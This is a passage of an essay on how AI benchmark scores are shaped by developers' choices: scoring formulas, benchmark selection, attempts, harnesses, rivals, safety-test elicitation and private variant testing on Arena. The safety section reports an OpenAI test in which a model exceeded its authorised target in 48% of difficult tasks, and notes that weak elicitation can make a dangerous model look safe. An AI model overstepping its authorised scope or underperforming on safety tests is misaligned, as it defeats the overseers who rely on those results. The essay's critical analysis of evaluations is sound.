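The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For C this is

4 / (1/1.2 + 1/1.2 + 1/1.2 + 1/0.1) = 4 / (2.5 + 10) = 0.32.

C's one bad result contributes 10 of the 12.5 in the denominator, so it outweighs the three good ones. Setting a minimum of 0.5 reduces that contribution to 2, and C wins again. All four rules are defensible. Someone who can discard a bad version and keep the original program would prefer C, while someone who has to accept whatever the agent produces might prefer D.

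A change in the scoring formula has reversed rankings on a real leaderboard. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks in speeding up real software, uses a harmonic mean with a minimum task score of 0.001. A task at that minimum adds 1,000 to the denominator, about twice what all 498 tasks would add together if the agent matched the expert on each. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in an agent's score. Raising the minimum to 0.5 moved the agent using Claude Opus 4.5 from first to third of eight and the one using Claude Opus 4.6 from third to first. Six of the eight agents changed rank, although their work was the same. Chen and colleagues do not claim that 0.5 is the correct minimum, and they think it reasonable to penalise severe slowdowns.

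The same eight agents also appear on GSO, a similar benchmark that counts only the tasks on which an agent at least matches the expert. The agent using GPT-5 came second on SWE-fficiency and seventh on GSO, so its developer would have had an obvious reason to prefer SWE-fficiency. The two benchmarks ranked 9 of the 28 pairs of agents in opposite orders. Applying GSO's rule to the SWE-fficiency results reduced this number to 6, which suggests that the scoring rules caused part of the disagreement and the tasks caused the rest.

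The averaging rule often makes little difference to rankings. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for work with long texts, ranks 26 models by a harmonic mean, and switching to an arithmetic or geometric mean moved no model by more than three places. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests how models use software tools in financial work, combines nine metrics. Dropping any one metric or replacing the mean with the median left its top three of 13 models unchanged. The models in these studies tended to be consistently good or consistently bad across measures. The rule matters more when a few results are extreme, as in SWE-fficiency.

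Dehghani and colleagues described the same problem in 2021 with scores on Atari video games, where researchers compare software with human players. In a few games, such as Atlantis, the software outscored people by orders of magnitude, and these games dominated the mean. Researchers were therefore switching to the median, but the median ignores how large the best and worst results are. On 46 games, the mean and the median ranked seven learning methods differently.

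The rule also affects how hard a ranking is to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculated that, in one benchmark of 24 tasks, a typical developer would have to train on test data for 13 tasks to top a ranking by mean score, but for 22 to top a ranking by average win rate.

### Changing one choice at a time

Most comparisons differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which choice changed the result. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, kept the data and forecasting methods fixed and varied the evaluation. They work for Field Nation, a marketplace where businesses hire technicians, and used 67 months of its sales records. The company's own method forecasts each month's sales from the same month of the previous year, adjusted for recent growth or decline.

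When Islam and Mohammed scored forecasts of the company's total sales, the company's simple method came second of 19, and none of the others was significantly better. On forecasts for 1,887 individual customers, it came twenty-third of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better. The two evaluations differed slightly in methods, dates and error measures, so Islam and Mohammed repeated them, using the same 19 methods and the same dates for both. The company's method again came second on total sales, and it came seventeenth on individual customers. Changing the error measure for total sales only moved it from second to first.

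This is because individual customers' ups and downs largely cancel out when added together. In a typical month, total sales moved by 7% of their average level, while the median customer's purchases moved by 32%. Almost any method can forecast the smooth total, so methods differ only on the erratic series. The cancellation is easily lost. When Islam and Mohammed divided the customers into five groups by size, each with more than a thousand members, the company's method had already dropped from second to fourteenth.

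A company selling this method could truthfully advertise the first result, and a competitor could truthfully advertise the second. The right evaluation depends on the purpose. A finance department planning next year's budget needs the total, while an account manager needs the forecast for each customer.

Islam and Mohammed also scored the methods on prediction intervals, the ranges in which a forecaster expects the true value to fall. The method with the best single-number forecasts ranked eleventh on intervals. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.39 across all customers and 0.02, or almost none, for customers with long gaps between purchases.

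One company's records are a narrow basis for a general claim, so Islam and Mohammed repeated the work on public data. On sales at ten Walmart stores, a method of the same design ranked first of seven for total sales and last for individual products. On Australian tourism data, where the individual series are already fairly smooth, it also fell from first to last, but only one of the six rivals was significantly better, which fits their explanation. The finding about intervals carried over less well. On the Walmart data the two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, and Islam and Mohammed could not explain the difference.

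### Other explanations for fragmented reporting

These experiments show that the choice of benchmarks or datasets can change which model ranks first. But the developers in Baack and colleagues' survey were not necessarily selecting favourable results, since there are at least three innocent reasons why their announcements would have few benchmarks in common.

Saturation is the best-documented reason for replacing a benchmark. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 language model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with higher rates among older ones. Developers who replace saturated benchmarks at different times and with different tests will produce a fragmented record even if they hide nothing.

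Models also gain new abilities that older tests do not cover. In the 2025 survey, all 12 benchmarks of strategic planning dated from 2025, as did 7 of the 13 that test how models coordinate several tools. New benchmarks have had little time to spread among developers. Finally, the survey included specialised models that generate images, audio and video, and a mathematics competition is not a relevant test for an image generator.

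The survey also can't show which results developers withheld. A benchmark missing from a blog post may be in the system card, which Baack and colleagues excluded from the survey because they wanted to study how companies present models to the public. Or the developer may never have run the test.

However, saturation can hide other reasons for omitting a benchmark. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no published scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, or on the mathematics test MATH-500. Indian models do best on these two tests. Several leading models score above 90% on MMLU, which is a good reason to drop it, but the paper notes that a developer may also omit a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons.

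### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about the missing scores, which outsiders could check by running the tests themselves.

| Explanation | Tests that developers leave out | What outsiders would find |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Older tests on which all leading models do well | Almost no difference between the model and its rivals |
| New abilities | Tests of abilities that are no longer new | About the same rank as on the published tests |
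| Specialisation | Tests of work the model is not meant for | Poor results, but only on that kind of work |
| Selective reporting | Tests on which rivals do better | A lower rank than on published tests of similar age, difficulty and subject |

The comparison in the last row has to be between similar tests, or a coding model's poor score on a poetry test would look like evidence of cherry-picking. Following one developer over several releases would also help. A developer that drops tests because they are saturated should have no reason to bring them back, but one that reports selectively may drop a test when its new model trails and bring it back when a later model leads.

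*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many benchmarks into a single estimate of each model's capability. The researchers compared estimates from nine benchmarks on which leading companies publish results with estimates from ten on which they do not. If companies trained for the published benchmarks or reported them selectively, the first set should make their models look more capable. The researchers found no statistically significant difference.

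That is some evidence against large distortions across the industry, although 19 benchmarks may be too few to detect a modest one. It is weaker evidence about individual developers, because the study counted a benchmark as published if any leading company had reported a result on it. If one company withheld a bad score on a coding test but published its score on a science test, and another company did the reverse, both tests would count as published and the comparison would miss the selection. A better version would sort the benchmarks separately for each model, by whether the model's developer had published its score.

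Such a study needs scores that developers did not publish, and running every model on every benchmark is expensive. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) explores a cheaper option: predicting a model's missing scores from the available ones. Outsiders can use a prediction as a rough guide, but it can't replace the test. It relies partly on developers' own figures, which may be too optimistic, according to the paper. It also assumes that a model follows the usual pattern, but a developer has most reason to hide a score when its model does unusually badly.

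Even a complete set of outside scores would not show which tests the developer had run before choosing. To learn that, outsiders would need the developer's own records or a list of benchmarks it had fixed in advance. Dau and colleagues likewise call a subset fair if the researchers chose it before computing any results. From about 2006 to 2011, they gave access to their archive only to people who informally promised to test on every dataset. Some of these researchers reported on a subset anyway, and Dau and colleagues suspect that some of them left the archive out of their references so that nobody would notice.

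## Choosing test settings and rivals

Even if all developers reported results on the same benchmarks, each would still choose how many tries a model gets at each question, how long it can work, which tools it can use and which tasks count, so one model can have several true scores on the same benchmark. Developers also choose which rivals to include in the table and which of their scores to print.

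### Attempts and voting

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails eight times in a row with probability 0.7⁸, or about 0.058. The chance that at least one of eight attempts is right is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁸ = 0.942.

| What counts as success on a question | Score |
|---|---|
| The first attempt is right | 30% |
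| At least one of eight attempts is right | 94% |
| More than half of eight attempts are right | 6% |
| All eight attempts are right | 0.007% |

The 94% figure fairly describes performance on work where someone can easily check the answers. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can let the model try eight times and keep a version that passes. A company that lets a model answer customers unsupervised has nobody checking the answers first, so the first and last rows are more useful to it.

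Some developers use majority voting, in which the model answers several times and software submits the most common answer. Voting helps when the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. On an arithmetic problem, the wrong answers may be spread over dozens of numbers, so a right answer that comes up 30% of the time will usually win. On a yes-or-no question, the other 70% of the votes all go to the same wrong answer, so voting lowers the score.

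The 94% figure also assumes that every question is equally hard for the model. A model that always solves 30% of the questions and never solves the rest scores 30% with any number of attempts. For a model with a 60% chance of solving each question in half of the test and no chance on the others, eight attempts raise the score from 30% to 50%. Readers therefore need the results for each question to convert one kind of score into another.

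Some model launches include scores of this kind. The programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a software reverse-engineering test. If the attempts were independent, its score on a single attempt could be anywhere from about 70% to 99.2%.

### Effort, tools and excluded tasks

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. In December 2024 ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, tested OpenAI's o3 on the first of them. Its co-founder François Chollet reported that o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit and 87.5% in a configuration that used 172 times as much computing power (quoted in Willison, 2024).

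The rival's effort setting matters as much as the new model's. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses comparisons of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Fable leads at its highest setting, "max", but ties with its competitors one step down. The first chart in OpenAI's announcement included Fable at max, where it looked extremely expensive. A developer could therefore show a rival at max to make it look expensive, or one step down to make it look no better than the developer's own model.

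When a model is tested with tools, the result can measure a larger system rather than the model alone. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For one maze game, the model wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict patrol movements. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who took the same test had no code interpreter.

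The study of embedding models showed that prompts also affect results, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* adds that the order in which a model completes the tasks can change them.

A developer may exclude some tasks from the score. A model that solves 300 of 500 tasks and crashes on 50 of the others scores 60% if the developer counts crashes as failures and 67% if the developer excludes them. Excluding crashes is reasonable when the testing equipment caused them, but less so when the model ran out of time.

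Broken tasks pose a harder problem. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI audited the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, found about 30% of them broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The best score had already reached 80.3%, so the leading model must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks, perhaps because it had memorized the expected answers or because the grading was too lenient. A score on the sound tasks alone would be more informative, but outsiders cannot calculate one because OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task. A developer that decides which tasks are broken after seeing which ones its model failed can also raise its score almost as much as it likes.

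### Twelve scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3, the third benchmark in ARC Prize's series, shows how much test settings can matter. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's company designed. For Astra, this harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations (compaction).

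| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

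The twelve scores run from 17.5% to 99.9%. Effort level made a large difference on the Standard harness but hardly any on the adapter. The adapter was cheaper at every effort level, so Astra's higher scores did not come from a bigger budget, whereas o3's extra points in 2024 did. ARC Prize's testing policy bases each score on a single run, so the difference between 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at max may be chance.

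The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% result without naming the harness. Readers could still find the lower result, because ARC Prize published both on launch day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

The gap remained when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. It scored 100%, but only with the provider adapter, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*. On the Standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the Standard harness, according to another Mowshowitz post that month, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Fable at 97.72%, presumably with the adapter. If so, Fable leads by almost 9 points on the Standard harness, but Astra leads by about 2 with the adapter.

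That results page gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and does not name the harness. A reader who compares GPT-5.6, at 7.78%, with GPT-6, at 99.95%, sees a gain of 92 points in two months. But GPT-5.6 was tested on the official harness, without the adapter's features. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's gain was about 55 points, so the change of harness exaggerated an improvement that was still very large.

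### The case for custom setups

OpenAI had argued for a different setup before GPT-6 came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff had investigated the poor results of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the 7.78%, and found two causes in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

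Both settings are part of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and other companies can use them in their own software. For someone deciding whether to use Sol, 38.3% is arguably the better estimate of what it can do, because few customers will use a model through a harness that removes its memory. ARC Prize accepted much of this argument and now reports both kinds of result. It treats one as a comparison of models under the same conditions and the other as a measure of how well a model performs with its maker's own tools.

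In remarks published in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out any harness that is built to solve the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, even if companies use different ones, provided that they report the settings and the cost. Under this rule, a company could still try many general settings and publish the best.

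A custom setup is harder to defend when only one side of a comparison uses it. The Decoder reported that Sol's 38.3% beat the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But OpenAI measured the 38.3% on the public games, whereas ARC Prize's leaderboard uses unpublished games. On the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard. If the new settings had the same proportional effect on the leaderboard's games, Sol would have scored about 22%, less than Opus 5. The comparison may also have been unfair to Sol, because The Decoder notes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested it through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered.

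OpenAI looked for a fault because its own model had done surprisingly badly. Such investigations can be honest and find real errors, as this one did, and still bias the published record. A developer has much more reason to examine a low score for its own model than for a rival's, so it corrects more of the errors that lower its own scores.

### The coding scores of September 2026

Within a few days around the start of September 2026, four companies announced models with scores on DeepSWE, a test of agentic coding, where a model works on software over many steps. Marie (2026) collected the scores in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*: 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By these scores, Meta had the best coding model and Anthropic was well behind.

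Marie argues that the numbers do not form a ranking because they come from different experiments. Google and Meta both took their rivals' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard run by DataCurve. OpenAI appears to have copied from Anthropic's table, since its own table repeats Anthropic's rows of comparison scores exactly on two other benchmarks. Copying a published score is not wrong in itself, and may be fairer than testing a rival on a harness its maker would not have chosen. Marie's objection is that a new model may be tested with the latest harness and the highest effort setting, while its rivals keep an older or lower-effort result.

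The same rival model can also have very different scores in different companies' tables.

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Meta's score for Opus 5 is 7 points lower than Anthropic's on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but 23 points higher on AutomationBench. Different benchmark versions, tools or time limits are a more likely explanation than an attempt to make Opus 5 look bad, since Meta also published the higher score.

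Disagreements of this size can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0 in a comparison of how fast its models work. That is higher than Opus 5's score in Meta's table but lower than Opus 5's score in Anthropic's. The harness alone could also account for the 8 points between first and last place on DeepSWE. Marie cites earlier work in which the SWE-agent researchers raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points by changing the software around it.

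A developer who has to quote a rival's published score could protect readers by using the highest one and giving its source and settings. It is better for one organisation to run all the models on the same harness.

### Weak rivals

A developer's own previous model is often the easiest rival to beat. Ganhotra gives the example of Expert-SWE, an internal OpenAI test on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI published no results for other companies' models and nothing about what the test contains. The comparison may help a customer decide whether to upgrade from GPT-5.4, but not whether to buy from OpenAI rather than another company.

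Scientific papers have the same weakness. In 2024, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim examined 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve partial differential equations faster than standard numerical methods. These equations describe things like airflow over a wing. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* reports that 60 of the 76 papers (79%) understated how well the standard methods perform.

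Researchers can easily do this by accident, even with a good rival method, because numerical methods can trade accuracy for speed. Such a method divides space into a grid and time into steps. In two dimensions, making the grid twice as fine in both directions and halving the time step requires eight times as many calculations. If a researcher runs the numerical method at that finer resolution, but the learned method only matches the accuracy of the coarser one, the reported speed-up includes a factor of eight that any user could have had by running the numerical method at the coarser resolution.

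A model's own score before training can also be a weak rival. Many papers claim that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, improves its reasoning. In 2025, Nikhil Chandak and colleagues tried to confirm this claim in seven papers. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, they did not find the improvements, because the papers had reported much lower scores for the models before this training than other sources had. Seven papers are too few to show how common the problem is, but a starting score that is too low could exaggerate the gain in any before-and-after comparison.

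Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly but scores only 45%, because a quarter of its correct answers are in a format the scoring software can't read. Training then teaches it the right format and nothing else, and its score rises to 60%. A paper might report this as a 15-point gain in reasoning, even though a better prompt or better scoring software would have raised the untrained model's score just as much. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* lists answer formats, prompt wording and input length limits as possible causes of low baseline scores.

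Human baselines involve a similar choice. *ARC-AGI-3* states that humans can solve 100% of its games, while OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%. These figures can both be true because the first measures whether people can solve the games at all and the second measures how efficiently a typical person plays. A model that scores 60% would fall far short of the first baseline but beat the second.

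### Safety tests, where a low score looks good

In most of these cases a developer benefits from a high score, but on tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, a low score looks better because it suggests that the model is safe to release. A dangerous model can still score low if the developer allows it only one attempt, gives it no tools or uses a poor prompt. The developer can also leave on the safeguards that make the model refuse, and then the score is little evidence of what someone could do after getting around them.

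Suppose a developer will add protections if its model can complete half of a set of dangerous tasks. A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt would probably fall below that threshold if it gets one attempt at each task, but far exceed it if it gets eight and only one has to succeed. The right number of attempts depends on the attacker. Someone who can quickly tell a working answer from a useless one benefits from all eight, unlike someone who would need weeks in a laboratory to check each answer.

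Evaluators call getting a model to perform as well as it can "elicitation". A high score on a dangerous task shows that the model has the ability, but a low score may only mean that the elicitation was poor. OpenAI found the faults in the ARC-AGI-3 harness because a low score puzzled its staff. But a low score on a test of bioweapons knowledge is good news for a developer, so the developer is under less pressure to look for a fault.

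Readers therefore need to know how a developer ran its safety tests. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the spring 2025 safety reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. STREAM's criteria cover the threat a test addresses, how testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's capabilities, the results, the comparison scores and the conclusions. The companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have followed it.

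Reed and colleagues counted 23 criteria. They found 16 that at least one report met at least partly for some test, including eight that were met fully. No report met the other seven. For any single test, the reports usually met far fewer criteria. The o3 report met, at least partly, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risks. The Claude report met 11 of 23 for its best-documented test, and the Gemini report met 5 of 19 for its best.

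None of the reports included a sample question or full details of the elicitation. For instance, Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons, and readers could not tell whether the questions required simple facts or detailed planning. Developers can reasonably withhold some of this material for security. Reed and colleagues suggest removing the sensitive parts of a sample question and letting an independent organisation check the full elicitation details.

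Missing comparison scores also made results hard to interpret. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

That virology test, whose questions are about fixing laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, also shows how the choice of format can hide progress. OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI's report therefore showed no improvement in an ability that had improved, perhaps because the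 easier version was near its ceiling. OpenAI disclosed the format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended one, so there is no sign that OpenAI chose it to hide anything.

These three reports were among the most detailed available, and Reed and colleagues excluded companies that had published too little to assess. The researchers' judgements are partly subjective, though they discussed disagreements as a group and invited the companies to respond. The findings are more than a year old and cover only one kind of risk.

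Flattering low numbers also appear in launch announcements. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra describes the company's own test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI's sentence gives that condition only for Sol, so a reader can't be sure that both models were tested under the same conditions. The strength of a 0% result also depends on the number of trials. At the 95% confidence level, zero failures in 50 independent trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and zero in 500 with a rate of up to about 0.6%.

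In the reports that Reed and colleagues compared, the companies also did not state which results would have changed their conclusions about risk. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but not how they would combine into an overall judgement. Without such a statement, a developer can explain away a worrying score after seeing it. Reed and colleagues recommend that developers state publicly in advance what kind of evidence would indicate a substantially higher risk, even if they remain free to revise their interpretation later.

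## Testing many private versions and publishing one

A developer can report every benchmark, use fair settings and compare its model with strong rivals, and still choose which version of the model the public sees. The best-documented case is on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where some developers tested many anonymous variants and published the score of one. The site's operators do not deny this, but they and their critics disagree about how much it raised scores and whether it was wrong.

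### How votes become a score

A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two models that the site picks, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway the visitor.

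A simple count of wins would be unfair to models that met strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model one score for its strength. If models A and B have scores S_A and S_B, the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)).

Arena's software finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. A model's chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 51.4% with a lead of 10 points, and 64% with a lead of 100 points.

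The formula is an approximation. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested it on 1.8 million votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts. They attribute this to voters deciding on the few details that differ between near-copies. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard order.

The leading models have similar scores. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary of the rankings, lists the top four at 1527, 1520, 1513 and 1511 for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, with two points between seventh place and tenth. An extra 11 points would have lifted Claude Fable 5.2 from seventh to third, but would have raised its chance of beating an equally rated opponent only from 50% to 51.6%.

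Arena now lists each model's rank with a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks that the error ranges allow. The ranks have no ties, so one model is always first even when its lead could be due to chance.

### From private test to public listing

Arena's policy as of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), describes how a developer can test an unreleased model. Arena adds the model to its site under an anonymous label and always pairs it with a publicly available model. Visitors vote without knowing that the model is new. The test runs until the score is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws the model. Arena then sends the developer the result privately and removes the model from the site.

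The developer can test several variants this way and release whichever it prefers. Only the released model appears on the public leaderboard. By April 2025, Arena had run more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with just over 400 evaluations of public models.

At that time, Arena also counted votes from the private test towards the public score. It listed a pre-tested model once the model had received 2,000 votes since testing began. A developer could therefore pick a variant because of its votes, and the same votes would also help determine its published score, which is how the winner's curse arises.

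### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The version that took second place on Chatbot Arena was a different one, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had customised to appeal to human voters.

Arena responded within days in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta had not interpreted the policy as Arena expected and should have made the customisation clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's head-to-head comparisons so that people could judge the answers themselves. It also added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten its rules.

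The experimental model's score may have accurately measured how much voters liked it, but readers mistook it for the score of the downloadable version. Testing the downloadable version corrected that mistake, which collecting more votes on the experimental version would not have done.

### The audit of April 2025

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of the site. It draws on about 2 million battles and covers 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 to look for private variants.

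The audit found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 from Google, one from the small startup Reka, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images, for a total of 43. Arena's point-by-point reply to the audit did not dispute these counts.

Singh and colleagues could not see the variants' scores, so the audit shows that Meta had many chances to pick a lucky or well-liked variant, but not how Meta chose one or how many points it gained.

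Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, or at its research arm, Cohere Labs. The other five came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The authors disclose Cohere's interest and explain that they began the study because its model Aya Expanse seemed to appear in too few battles. That interest is a good reason to check their interpretation, especially where it favours smaller companies.

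Arena's first defence was that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, so developers can't simply report the highest score from their tests. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this defence disappointing because a developer can still release whichever variant scored highest. He asked for a footnote to each leading score giving the number of variants tested and the scores of the unreleased ones.

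### Two pairs of Cohere models

The scores of Meta's variants were secret, so Singh and colleagues ran their own test in March 2025. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling Arena that they were the same. They also entered two checkpoints (saved versions) of a larger model. Both were serious candidates for release, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks.

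| Models entered | Higher score | Lower score | Models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1069 (±19/23) | 1052 (±21/22) | 4 |
| Two checkpoints of Aya-Vision-32B | 1097 (±29/25) | 1059 (±18/23) | 9 |

Arena objected that the paper had left out the error ranges, which Arena had given to Singh and colleagues. The revised paper includes them. Arena also pointed out that the ranges for the identical copies overlap, so the scores are not evidence that the copies differ in quality.

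A developer that published only the higher score would have passed four models by luck, even though nobody thought the identical copies differed in quality. The published score would be 8.5 points above the average of the two. With error ranges this wide, two identical models can be expected to differ by about 12 points, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. A single pair illustrates the effect but is a poor measure of its size.

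Voters probably did prefer one checkpoint to the other. The error ranges overlap slightly, but this does not prove that the difference is due to chance. If these are 95% ranges and the errors are independent, two equally good models would show a gap of 38 points or more only about 3% of the time. If a developer released the preferred checkpoint, that checkpoint would probably keep much of its lead as more votes came in.

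### How much luck adds

Singh and colleagues also simulated the benefit of testing many variants. The original version showed a gain of more than 100 points, but Arena criticised it for drawing scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary variance. The criticism is sound, because the expected gain is proportional to the standard deviation the simulation assumes.

The revised version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two different figures for the gain from testing many variants privately and publishing the best one. Its summary gives about 100 points from 10 variants, while its main text gives about 50 points from 20. These can't come from the same simulation, because testing more variants should not halve the gain. The 50-point figure is more credible because the main text describes a better method, which simulates individual battles and calculates Bradley-Terry scores from them.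 Neither figure appears in the abstract of the paper as later published at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, or in the text of the conference slides.

Arena ran its own simulation, starting from real voting data and entering identical variants so that any advantage had to be luck. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes, the best score was about 11 points too high. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the dispute, argues that this bias grows slowly with the number of variants and shrinks as votes accumulate.

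A rough calculation supports Arena's estimate. Suppose a variant receives *n* votes, with no ties, against evenly matched opponents whose scores are well known. Its win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. Near 50%, each percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 points on Arena's scale, so the score has a standard error of about 347/√*n*. The expected inflation from publishing the best of *N* equally good variants is this standard error multiplied by the expected maximum of *N* independent standard normal draws.

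| Votes per variant | Standard error | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | +17 | +22 | +25 |
| 3,000 | 6 points | +10 | +13 | +14 |
| 10,000 | 3 points | +5 | +7 | +8 |

For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, the result is 14 points, close to Arena's 11. Ties would bring it closer still, because they make scores less noisy. But assuming 3,000 votes favours Arena's case, because its policy allows a private test to end after 1,000. The error ranges of the two identical Cohere models are also about what 1,000 votes would produce. After 1,000 votes each, the top score among 27 equally good variants would be about 22 points too high. On the leaderboard of November 2026, 22 points would have lifted the model in tenth place to second.

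However, luck alone can't explain a 50-point gain from 20 variants. That would require the scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, but with 1,000 votes per variant, noise contributes only 11. More than 80% of the gain would then have to come from real differences in how much voters liked the variants. Arena makes the same objection in its technical note, arguing that the simulation mixes up noise with the choice of a better model. Arena considers it part of a benchmark's job to help developers find their best model.

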